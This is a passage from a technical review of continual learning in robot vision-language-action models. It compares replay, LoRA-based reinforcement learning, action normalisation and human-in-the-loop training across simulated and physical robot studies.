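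Network size and pretraining both seem to contribute. When the researchers trained the π0 network from random weights with 20 percent replay, it didn't forget either, but its success rate just after learning was only 65.5 percent, against 86.3 percent for the pretrained version. Much smaller versions, also without pretraining, lost up to 11 points. So with plenty of replay, a large network may be enough to prevent forgetting, and pretraining mainly improves success on the tasks. Pretraining reduces forgetting more noticeably when the replay buffer is small.

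### The same models without replay

Without replay, π0 lost 69.6 points on Object and GR00T lost 75.2. On Long, the losses were 56.2 and 75.8. EWC barely helped, with losses of 60.8 and 76.6 on Object. Liu and colleagues' small transformer lost 76 points on Object in 2023, so the large models lost nearly as much as a small one.

The researchers froze GR00T's vision and language parts and trained only the part that produces actions. The model therefore processed images and instructions exactly as before, but it still lost most of its old skills. A VLA's resistance to forgetting depends on replay, and a robot whose developer relied on pretraining alone would probably lose most of its earlier skills.

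But the lost skills were often easy to restore. The researchers used π0 with the ten-frame buffer and examined each task after the model had learned the next one. They first swapped parts between the versions of the model from before and after it learned the next task. Putting either the newer vision-language part or the newer action part into the older model reduced success on the old task. The vision-language part caused the larger drop, probably because the movements in these tasks are more alike than the scenes.

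The researchers then took the newer vision-language part and trained on the old task again, with all of its demonstrations. π0 regained its earlier best score in 6 to 11 percent of the original training time, or roughly 600 to 1,050 steps instead of 10,000. The small transformer needed 33 percent on Goal and between 136 and 187 percent on the other suites, so relearning usually took longer than learning the first time. Much of what π0 had learned about the old task must still have been in its weights, even though it could no longer perform the task.

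This is encouraging, but the practical benefit is limited. The robot had learned only one other task in between, and a skill might be harder to recover after nine. Recovery also required the full set of old demonstrations, and a developer who has kept those could have replayed some of them while training the robot on the new task. The robot's owner would have to notice the lost skill, which might happen only when the robot failed at it.

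### Choosing which frames to replay

If a small buffer is enough, the choice of frames matters more. In *PHASER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that random sampling neglects short but decisive parts of a task. When the robot opens a drawer in LIBERO-Goal, reaching for the handle takes 85 percent of the time and pulling it takes 15 percent. A random sample of 110 frames would contain about 94 of the reach and 16 of the pull. PHASER gives each phase an equal share, which here is 55 frames. A person marks the phases, which takes less than five minutes per task.

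PHASER also compares each old phase with the new task by instruction, appearance and movement, and more often replays phases that look similar but need a different movement. For example, while the robot learns to put a bowl on a cabinet, PHASER often replays twisting the knob of the nearby stove. Learning the new task is most likely to overwrite the old movement in such cases, because similar images now require different actions.

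Chen and colleagues tested three VLAs with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of weights and is explained in the next part. All methods had about the same amount of memory. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training, in percent.

| Model and suite | Plain replay | With favoured phases | With favoured phases and equal shares (PHASER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 77.6 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
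| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 54.6 | 23.4 | 85.8 |
| QwenGR00T, Goal | 51.6 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
| QwenGR00T, Long | 31.4 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| QwenOFT, Goal | 39.4 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| QwenOFT, Long | 33.0 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

PHASER beat plain replay by 10 to 40 points in all six cases. In five of them, most of the gain came from favouring certain phases, and equal shares added at most 7 points. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT on Long, where favouring phases without guaranteed shares made the policy much worse.

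The evidence for the method as a whole is stronger than the evidence that short contact phases are the weak point. Under plain replay, the error varied widely between phases but did not depend on their length. In another test, Chen and colleagues removed all stored frames of each task's opening phase and used the space for the other phases. Average success for QwenGR00T on Long fell from 48.6 to 16.0 percent, below plain replay. This shows that every phase needs some replay, but the opening phase is usually the approach to an object, not a brief contact.

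An automatic method for finding the phases worked about as well as a person in most settings, but it reached only 63.6 percent for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, worse than plain replay.

Plain replay did much worse here than in the earlier study. With 1,000 frames per task, QwenGR00T lost 46.7 points on Goal, while GR00T N1.5 lost 2.3 (averaged over stages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable). Chen and colleagues point out that the action parts of their two Qwen models started largely from scratch. That can't be the whole explanation, because a π0 with no robot pretraining lost only about 3 points on Goal. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times that of π0 and five times that of GR00T, and the larger updates may have overwritten more. The resistance of VLAs to forgetting may therefore depend on small training updates.

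### Reinforcement learning without replay

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting even though their main method used no replay. They trained only a small set of added weights, and the policies learned from their own attempts instead of demonstrations.

The added weights come from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

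W = W₀ + B × A

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. After training, the developer can add B × A to W₀, which leaves the network no larger than before.

For reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works as follows:

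1. The policy attempts a task in groups of eight.
2. Each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage: (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO also limits each round of updates, because its training objective stops improving once an action becomes 28 percent more likely, or 20 percent less likely, than it was during the attempts.

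If all eight attempts fail, they all have the same score and the policy learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues therefore first trained their starting model, the 7-billion-weight OpenVLA-OFT, on some LIBERO demonstrations (10 for Spatial and Object, 432 for Long) and chose tasks at which it sometimes succeeded. The policy learned five tasks per suite, with 10,240 attempts at each task, or 5,120 on Long. The table gives the final average success on the five tasks, in percent.

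| Method | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| Separate LoRA weights for each task | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay (replays the old model's outputs) | 73.4 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| SLCA (slower learning in the vision-language part) | 69.9 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
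| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| RETAIN (adds only half of each weight change) | 66.0 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning, which normally fails, beat all six continual learning methods on every suite. It lost 0.3 points on Spatial and 1.0 on Object, and gained 2.4 on Long. There was almost no forgetting to prevent, so the restrictions that EWC, SLCA and RETAIN put on learning brought little benefit. Sequential fine-tuning beat separate LoRA weights for each task by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. Separate weights prevent both interference and sharing between tasks, so using one shared set added little.

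Joint training still scored 0.7 to 4.6 points higher than sequential fine-tuning. Where the gap was largest, Hu and colleagues closed it by doubling the number of attempts at the weakest task. On five unpractised tasks per suite, sequential fine-tuning outperformed the starting model in every suite and joint training in Spatial and Long.

The result also held across changes to the camera, lighting, robot position and task order, and with other models and simulators. Average forgetting stayed below 2 points. The policy also retained its skills well over a sequence of 30 tasks. However, low forgetting didn't always mean a good policy. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, π0 improved from 18.9 to only 29.5 percent.

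### What happens when one ingredient is missing

Hu and colleagues repeated the Spatial experiment once without reinforcement learning, once without the large pretrained model and once without LoRA. The table's scores just after learning are calculated from the published final scores and average losses. All figures are in percent.

| Version | At the start | Just after learning each task | At the end | Tasks never practised, at the end |
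|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.9 | 81 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 93 | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| Small network, 12 million weights | 66.8 | 22 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| No LoRA, all weights trained | 56.9 | 40 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The imitation run learned each task better than the full method did, but then lost an average of 78.7 points to forgetting. π0 and GR00T also had large losses when they imitated demonstrations without replay. The most likely reason the two studies found such different amounts of forgetting is therefore the way their policies learned.

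The other two runs failed differently, in that just after training on a task, the policies were on average worse at it than the starting model had been. Training on the early tasks wiped out most of the ability to do the later ones, and the policies never fully regained it. So the results show that reinforcement learning failed badly without a large pretrained model or LoRA, but not that either is necessary once training is stable. Hu and colleagues didn't change the learning rate when they removed LoRA, and smaller steps might have prevented some of the damage.

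LoRA doesn't seem to protect old skills by limiting the number of directions in which the weights can change. With a rank of 512 instead of 32, the corrections had an effective rank of about 303, close to the 325 of full training, yet the policy lost only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the damage from full training to a few layers that changed drastically. The total change in the weights was also about ten times as large without LoRA, which may explain the damage just as well.

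To explain why large models forget less, they measured how strongly updates for new tasks affected weights that mattered to the old ones:

interference = Σ f_i × g_i² / Σ g_i²

Here f_i is a weight's importance to the pretraining tasks, estimated as in EWC and scaled so that the largest value is 1. g_i is the slope of the new task's error with respect to that weight. The result was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. This fits the idea that a network with billions of weights can change in many directions without harming old skills. But the scaling makes the comparison uncertain, because one extremely important weight in the large model would shrink f_i for all its other weights.

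### Why learning from its own attempts may protect a policy

Hu and colleagues base their explanation of the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning on the work of Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. That work links forgetting to how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over situations:

distance = Σ new(a) × ln(new(a) / old(a))

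The sum runs over the possible actions a, and old(a) and new(a) are their probabilities before and after training.

Suppose a robot picks up a mug by the rim 60 percent of the time, by the side 39 percent and by the handle 1 percent. On a new task the rim no longer works, but the side and the handle both do. If a person demonstrates the task and always uses the handle, imitation raises the probability of the handle towards 100 percent, and the policy's distance from the old policy approaches ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.6. In reinforcement learning, the robot at first tries the side 39 times as often as the handle, so most of the early reward comes from using the side. If the policy settles on the side, the distance is ln(1 / 0.39) = 0.9. Both policies solve the task, but the one trained by reinforcement learning has changed much less.

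GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but Hu and colleagues set it to zero. Any tendency to stay close to that policy must therefore come from the on-policy data and the limits on each update. That tendency isn't enough by itself, since the runs without LoRA or a large model also used on-policy data and lost almost everything.

The same mechanism also limits what the policy can learn. If a robot could succeed only by grasping the handle, a policy that tried that grasp 1 percent of the time would need about 100 attempts per success, and one that never tried it would learn nothing, a problem imitation doesn't have. Reinforcement learning may forget less partly because it stays closer to what the policy can already do, so it seems better suited to improving existing skills than to teaching new movements.

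Learning from success and failure also requires little capacity from LoRA. Each attempt provides at most one bit of information, success or failure, so five tasks with 10,240 attempts each provide at most 51,200 bits. Hu and colleagues' model has about 100 million LoRA weights. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies an action at every step, which may be why LoRA sometimes limits imitation learning but did not limit learning here.

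### What simulation leaves out

Outside a simulator, those 51,200 attempts would take a single robot about 36 days without a break if each took a minute, including the reset. The warehouse arm described earlier could make as many picks in 51 hours, because new packages keep arriving and nobody has to restore the scene. In a kitchen, somebody would have to put the bowl back after every attempt. A policy in a simulator can also fail thousands of times while it learns without breaking any real objects.

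A simulator also has the exact position of every object, so it can score each attempt without error. With a real robot, a person or a program working from camera images has to judge success. GRPO depends heavily on correct scores. If seven of eight attempts fail and the program scores one of the failures as a success, that failure gets the same advantage as the real success.

The tasks are much more alike than a robot's jobs would be. In all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot puts a bowl on a plate, so practising one version may well preserve the others. The Long suite is more varied, and GR00T forgot much more on it with a 2 percent buffer. Every task also comes with its own instruction, which serves as a task label. The robot's body stays the same within each LIBERO sequence, with no loosened joints or shifted cameras, so the experiments don't test whether an old demonstration is still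 correct after the robot has worn down.

These simplifications make simulation very good for isolating causes. Hu and colleagues could start four versions of a method on the same tasks and change one ingredient in each, and researchers in the π0 experiments could swap parts between copies of a model from before and after a task. On physical robots, such comparisons are slow, and the hardware may change between runs. Simulation is therefore better for showing why a policy forgets than for predicting how much a robot will forget in real use. Experiments with physical arms have already challenged the finding that a small replay buffer is enough to protect a VLA from forgetting.

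## Physical robots taught a sequence of tasks by demonstration

Zhu and colleagues taught a physical two-armed robot ten tasks in sequence. They argue that simulated tests overestimate how well vision-language-action models retain old skills. Part of that criticism is justified, but their results also support the most practical finding from simulation, that replaying a little data from earlier tasks prevents most forgetting.

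### Ten tasks for one arm or two

Zhu and colleagues started from π0.5, a pretrained VLA with about 2.7 billion weights, and trained all of them. Five of the tasks need one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five need both arms, such as folding a T-shirt or putting a bag in a cardboard box and closing the lids. People demonstrated the tasks by moving a leader arm that a second arm copied, giving 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task and 300 of each two-armed task.

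The robot earns partial credit. Hanging the cup is worth four points: one for grasping it, one for bringing it within 3 centimetres of the peg, one for pushing it inwards onto the peg, and one if it stays there. A robot that drops the cup near the peg gets two points, or 50 out of 100. The robot loses half a point for some mistakes, such as knocking over a cola can. Partial credit gets more information out of each slow trial, but it makes some scores ambiguous. Pressing the button is worth three points, so a score of 33.3 could mean that the robot pressed it in a third of its attempts, or that it lined up with the button every time and never got closer.

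Each task got 4,000 training steps (weight updates). With replay, every task after the first got 5,000, about 1,000 of them on stored demonstrations of old tasks. Replay therefore took 24,000 steps for a sequence of five tasks, and joint training got the same number. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the five tasks.

| Training | One arm, final score | One arm, backward transfer | Two arms, final score | Two arms, backward transfer |
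|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| Joint training | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

After sequential fine-tuning on the one-armed tasks, the robot scored 0 on hanging the cup, meaning it no longer even grasped the cup. With replay, it scored at least 95 on every task in both sequences.

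Zhu and colleagues' results table leaves out the scores just after each task, but it contains enough to check the backward transfer. For sequential fine-tuning on the one-armed tasks:

1. The separate policies scored 97.5, 100, 52 and 85 on tasks 2 to 5, a total of 334.5.
2. Forward transfer, the average gain over those policies, was +11.6. Over four tasks that is 46.4 points, so the scores just after learning tasks 2 to 5 add up to 380.9.
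3. Removing task 5 (85) and adding task 1 (100, the same as the separate policy, because nothing came before it) gives 395.9 for the first four tasks.
4. At the end, those four tasks scored 20, 0, 20 and 32, a total of 72.
5. Backward transfer is therefore (72 − 395.9) / 4 = −81.0.

This matches the published figure. The same steps give −68.5 for the two-armed tasks, which differs from the published −68.6 only by rounding.

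The calculation also shows that nearly all of the forward transfer came from the towel. Just after training, the cup, the button and the towel together scored 295.9 of a possible 300, so the towel must have scored at least about 96, while a policy trained on the towel alone scored 52. The policy had already trained for 12,000 steps with these arms and cameras before it reached the towel, and 4,000 steps alone may be too few for a difficult task. The score of 52 could also come from one unlucky run, since all the experiments used the same random seed.

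### Why replay beat joint training

Replay's lead of about 14 points over joint training is surprising. Zhu and colleagues think that updates for different tasks conflict when the policy learns everything at once. But on the one-armed tasks, most of the gap comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay 100. Without it, joint training averages 94.9 and replay 96.5. The two-armed tasks are better evidence, because replay scored 7 to 23 points higher on all five.

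The comparison also used a fixed amount of compute. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), which tests a lifelong VLA on ten LIBERO tasks and shows it on a real robot, instead runs joint training until it converges and treats the result as an upper bound. Longer joint training might have narrowed the gap on the real arms too.

In another respect, equal computing favors joint training, because it assumes that the owner trains the robot once, after collecting all the demonstrations. A robot that has to work after every new task would need retraining each time on all the tasks so far. At 4,800 steps per task, five rounds would take 4,800 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 72,000 steps, three times as many as replay.

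### How much to store and how often to replay it

Zhu and colleagues' buffer has a fixed total size, which the old tasks share. The standard size is 20 percent of the number of demonstrations for one task. For the one-armed tasks, that is 100 demonstrations, or 25 from each of four old tasks. Shrinking the buffer to 2 percent, which leaves two demonstrations per task by the end, lowered backward transfer only from +1.5 to +0.25. At 0.2 percent, where the program keeps its minimum of one demonstration per task, backward transfer was −8.95.

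The last figure is close to a result from simulation, where π0 lost an average of 11.7 points with 100 stored frames per task, also about one demonstration. This agreement is hard to see from the percentages, because 0.2 percent was ten frames in the simulated study but is a whole demonstration here.

How often the policy trained on the buffer mattered more than its size, at least over the range that Zhu and colleagues tested.

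| Share of training steps on old tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 50% | +8.68 |

Replaying old tasks half the time produced the largest later gain on them, an average of 8.68 points, but not the best policy. Because scores can't exceed 100, those tasks must have averaged 91.3 or less just after training, compared with about 96 when 20 percent of training was replay. Zhu and colleagues confirm that replaying half the time made new tasks harder to learn, and they chose 20 percent. Replaying half the time would also lengthen training from 5,000 to 8,000 steps per task, because their program keeps 4,000 steps for the new task whatever the share of replay.

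Storage was hardly a constraint, since a demonstration takes up about 9 megabytes and 100 of them fit in less than a gigabyte. A developer who teaches a robot by demonstration can probably keep every demonstration and should put more effort into choosing how often to replay them.

### Alternating between one arm and two

In a harder test, the robot learned all ten tasks in one sequence that switched between one-armed and two-armed tasks. The standard 20 percent replay was no longer enough to prevent forgetting. The policy lost much of its ability on two-armed tasks whenever it learned a one-armed task, probably because one-armed training taught it to keep the other arm still.

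Zhu and colleagues raised the replay share to 30 percent and sampled two-armed demonstrations twice as often as one-armed ones. Backward transfer then averaged −2.7 and forward transfer +8.7. This is a good result for ten such different tasks, but they introduced the new settings after the standard ones had failed on the same sequence. Choosing these settings also required knowing which skills were easily lost, and an owner adding an eleventh task might learn that only after the robot had lost an old skill.

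### Whether real arms forget more than simulated ones

Zhu and colleagues distrust simulated tests because the tasks are too alike, the models' pretraining data may include them, and researchers scale the robot's actions with data from tasks it hasn't reached yet. They conclude that vision-language-action models (VLAs) forget more on real robots than earlier work in simulation reported.

The figures don't really support that conclusion for policies trained without replay. Policies on the real arms lost 82 percent of what they had just learned on the one-armed tasks and 74 percent on the two-armed ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports equivalent losses of 76 to 89 percent for π0 and GR00T. The loss was similar when Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. The reassuring results from simulation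 all came from training with replay or reinforcement learning.

This comparison is rough because the simulated study averaged its losses over all later stages and counted only complete successes, while the real-robot study gave partial credit for failed attempts. The real robot's losses might look worse under pass-or-fail scoring. But Zhu and colleagues changed the robot, the model, the tasks and the scoring at once, so they can't attribute the forgetting to physical data. Rebuilding the same ten tasks in a simulator and training the same model on them would be a much better test.

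In simulation without replay, task similarity did little to prevent forgetting. π0 lost more on LIBERO-Object, where the tasks are nearly identical, than on the varied Long suite. Similarity did help with a small buffer of 100 stored frames per task, where π0 lost 4.3 points on Object and 22.9 on Long. The objection therefore partly holds for small buffers, although Zhu and colleagues' tasks were very varied and the robot still lost only 9 points with one stored demonstration of each.

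The objection about pretraining is harder to test. If a model's pretraining data already included thousands of examples of bowls being put on plates, its good score may come from that data rather than from continual learning. The simulated study included a version of π0 pretrained on images and text but not on robot data. With 1,000 stored frames per task, it averaged 89.9 percent success and lost only 1.6 points, so robot pretraining can't explain why it kept its skills. Robot pretraining may explain some of the advantage that the full π0 had with the smallest buffer. The problem remains with real arms, because π0.5 also learned from large robot datasets, which may well include bowls, cups and towels.

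### How a new task can change the meaning of an old output

The remaining objection concerns a step that most papers barely mention. Joint movements come in different units and sizes, so developers rescale them to run from about −1 to 1 before training. This is called action normalisation. For each joint, the program finds a low value that only 1 percent of the demonstrated movements fall below, and a high value that only 1 percent exceed. A movement a then becomes

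scaled a = 2 × (a − low) / (high − low) − 1.

The network learns to output scaled values, and the robot reverses the formula to get real movements.

Suppose a joint moves between −2 and +2 degrees per step while the robot stacks bowls (these numbers are invented). A movement of 1 degree becomes 2 × (1 − (−2)) / 4 − 1 = 0.5. The policy learns to output 0.5 at that moment, and the robot converts it back to 1 degree.

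The next task is folding a towel, where the same joint moves between −8 and +8 degrees. If the developer recalculates the range, an output of 0.5 now means 4 degrees. When the robot goes back to the bowls, the joint moves four times too far, even though no weight in the network has changed.

Keeping the old range avoids this, but the towel's 8 degrees then becomes 2 × 10 / 4 − 1 = 4, which is far outside the usual limits. The policy has to learn outputs much larger than any it has produced before.

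The simulated studies solved both problems by computing one range from all the tasks in advance, but this isn't possible for a robot in use. Zhu and colleagues instead computed the range from the first task in each sequence and used it for the rest, which worked better than the two alternatives they tried.

### A range fixed before the first task

That choice turned out to depend on luck. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeated the experiment with the tasks in different orders, starting with either pressing the button or placing the cola cans. Every version used 20 percent replay, and the table gives the final average score.

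| Where the range comes from | One arm, original order | One arm, new order | Two arms, original order | Two arms, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| The first task | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Each task's own data in training, the first task's in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Recalculated at each stage from new and stored data | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
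| Separate recordings (FAN) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

When movements were scaled to the first task's range, replay on the same robot and tasks scored 97.2 in one order and 45.7 in another. The button and cola-can tasks involve narrower movements in some joints. Scaled to those narrower ranges, later movements were up to 12 times larger than with FAN in the one-armed sequence and up to 35 times larger in the two-armed one. Zhu and colleagues' near-perfect scores for replay therefore depended on a favourable first task.

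Recalculating the range at each stage caused forgetting, with an average backward transfer of −22.7. Replaying the stored demonstrations didn't fully reverse it, even though they used the new scale too. Training on one scale and running the robot on another was the worst choice. Its backward transfer was only −1.4, but that was because the policy barely learned the later tasks and so had little to forget.

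FAN, short for foresight action normalization, takes the range from a few recordings made before the first task:

1. A person lists the kinds of work the robot is likely to do and breaks them down into basic movements, such as reaching, grasping, pushing and rotating.
2. Someone steers the arms through these movements at different heights, in different directions and with one or both arms. Hong and colleagues made eight such recordings, without using any objects from the ten tasks.
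3. The program calculates the range from the recordings once and never changes it.

Each joint's range has to suit the task. When Hong and colleagues made the range 2.5 times wider, the average score fell by about 24 points in both of the sequences they tested. A wide range magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 in the network's output becomes an error of 0.2 degrees in a joint with a range of −2 to +2 degrees, and 0.5 degrees in one with a range of −5 to +5. Using the arm's mechanical limits as the range would therefore probably work badly.

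FAN seems worth trying on any robot that learns tasks in sequence, because eight recordings produce such a large gain. But people have to anticipate which movements the robot will need. Hong and colleagues fixed the recordings before revealing the order of the tasks, but the laboratory had published results on the same ten tasks four months earlier and must have had a good idea of the movements required. A kitchen the researchers had never seen would be a fairer test. If a task needed movements well outside the recorded range, the old problem would return.

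This is the most convincing of the three objections. The simulated studies had an advantage that a deployed robot lacks, and their replay results might have been worse without it. But the objection doesn't explain why sequential fine-tuning fails, since fine-tuning failed in simulation even with that advantage.

### Other sequences that end on a real arm

Some studies use a real robot only to show the result. In *Preserving and Combining Knowledge in Robotic Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Meng, Bing and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm by reinforcement learning on one task at a time, without human demonstrations. Their system, LEGION, represents each instruction as numbers and sorts tasks into groups with a statistical model that can add groups as new tasks arrive. A real arm then performed the tasks and combined several skills to clean a table.

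Meng and colleagues froze all the weights before using the real arm. LEGION is therefore evidence that skills learned in sequence can transfer from simulation to hardware, but it doesn't show that a robot can keep learning on the hardware. Learning only in simulation may be enough for a job that a simulator can reproduce well.

*Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) comes closer to Zhu and colleagues' mixed sequence. Its robot, controlled by a system called Optimus-R, first learns four one-armed tasks and then five new ones, some of which need both arms. The real block-stacking task uses the same movements as a task in RoboTwin, the simulator the paper also uses. This is sensible engineering, but it means a test on real hardware can overlap with earlier training.

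### One laboratory and ten tidy tasks

The evidence on replay and scaling comes from one group, one type of arm and one pretrained model. Hong and colleagues' figures for the first-task range in the original orders are identical to Zhu and colleagues', so they probably come from the same runs rather than a replication. Each of Hong and colleagues' scores is the average of ten trials, so one complete failure lowers a task's score by up to 10 points and the five-task average by up to 2. FAN's small lead or deficit in the original orders therefore means little, but the differences of 25 points or more in the new orders are much harder to explain by chance.

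The tasks also arrive in a far more orderly way than on the picking arm's belt. A person announces each task and supplies hundreds of clean demonstrations, and the program sorts its buffer when the task ends. At a minute per demonstration, including the reset, a person would need more than eight hours to give 500 demonstrations of each new skill.

As in LIBERO, the robot's body stays the same throughout, so old demonstrations never go out of date. All the training data come from people who did the task well, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A robot can get that practice only by acting for itself.

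## Physical robots that improve from their own attempts

There are good theoretical reasons to train a robot on the situations its own mistakes create, but doing so on real hardware requires rewards, corrections and resets. People still supply many of these, so their available time limits how long a robot can keep learning.

### Practice without resets

Researchers tried early on to remove the need for a person to reset the scene. *Leave No Trace* (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to undo it. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues gave a robot several tasks that fit together, so that the end of one was a starting point for another. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues point out a limit of learned resets. A robot that could restore any scene after any failure might already have most of the skill it is supposed to be learning.

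Sharma and colleagues introduced EARL, a benchmark for reset-free learning, in 2021. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) credits EARL with formalizing the problem, but argues that autonomous practice systems still choose what a robot should practise next without considering the robot time and human attention each attempt takes, or the wear it causes to the robot's parts.

In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that combines human demonstrations and corrections with the robot's own attempts. It reached expert-level performance on complex tasks, but according to *SOP* (2026), it used a single robot and needed separate training for each task.

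### Marking each action as better or worse

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on a similar mixture of data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call their method RECAP. They first fine-tune a pretrained VLA on demonstrations of a task, then go through these steps one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
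2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
3. For each action, a program compares the prediction at that moment with the prediction 50 steps later. If the robot made enough progress, the program marks the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
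4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra piece of text in its input.

When the robot is deployed, the VLA's input always includes the positive mark, so the model produces the kind of action that accompanied good progress in training.

The measure of progress in step 3 is called the advantage:

advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, and the advantage also subtracts the 50 steps taken. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 1,000 more steps. If the prediction is 900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = +50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot fumbled a sleeve and the prediction is 980, the advantage is −980 + 1,000 − 50 = −30. Instead of using zero as the threshold for a positive mark, Amin and colleagues generally set it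 so that about 40 percent of the new data count as positive. On the easiest laundry task, where the policy was reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10 percent did.

The marks matter because a successful attempt can include half a minute of clumsy movement, which a policy that copied whole successful attempts would also copy. RECAP can also use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them. On the same laundry data, two established methods (PPO and one that gives better actions more weight) struggled to improve on the model trained from demonstrations.

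The main baseline is that model, which had seen demonstrations but none of the robot's own attempts. RECAP more than doubled its successful completions per hour for making espresso and for folding a button-up shirt, and roughly halved its failure rate. Success was above 90 percent on every task except the shirt. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections raised successful completions per hour by 50 percent. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round before doubling after the second, so a factory that updated its robots after every round would have had to accept the drop.

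In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the baseline often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. The results from folding T-shirts and shorts are therefore safer evidence that the robot's own attempts are enough for it to improve.

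Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. They don't give a success rate for the 13-hour run. The espresso policy came from a single round of training on 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. Since RECAP changes the weights only between rounds, the 13-hour run is evidence that a finished policy can keep working, but it provides little evidence about learning over a long period.

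### Sending updates back within minutes

In RECAP, a robot's mistake doesn't affect its policy until the whole round is over. *SOP* describes a system that the robot maker AgiBot used to shorten this delay. Several robots run the same policy, and each uploads an episode (one attempt, including any corrections) when it ends. A learner in the cloud trains continuously on the uploads and sends back new weights, which typically arrive within seconds to tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new weights only between episodes, so the policy never changes during an attempt.

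The learner divides its training equally between tasks. Within each task, it mixes the robots' new data with the original human demonstrations, according to its recent errors on each:

share of new data = exp(α × L_new) / (exp(α × L_new) + exp(L_old))

L_new and L_old are the average errors over the last 200 updates, and α is a number above 1 that favours new data. For example, if the errors were 0.5 on new data and 0.3 on old, and α were 1.5, new data would make up 61 percent of the mixture. As the policy learns to handle the new situations, L_new falls and the old demonstrations get a larger share. The program keeps the share of new data between 20 and 80 percent, so at least 20 percent of the training data is always old. This is a form of replay, and the minimum share of old data happens to match the 20 percent that Zhu and colleagues settled on for their two-armed robot.

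In the main experiment, ten robots trained one shared policy for three hours on restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The policy learned to copy operators' corrections using HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger. Its success rate reached 94 percent on restocking, 96 percent on laundry and 98 percent on boxes, well above what the same method achieved without SOP. RECAP also improved when SOP supplied it with fresh data, but it performed worse than HG-DAgger, especially on restocking. *SOP* attributes this gap to the difficulty of learning a value function that covers so many different products.

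A smaller experiment, on restocking alone, varied the number of robots. The last column is the number of robots multiplied by the minutes.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours (%) | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5 | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 71.7 | 287 |

*SOP* calls this scaling near-linear, which is generous. Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65 percent more total robot time to reach the same performance. That may be acceptable when speed matters most, but it means more wear on the robots and probably more supervision for the same improvement.

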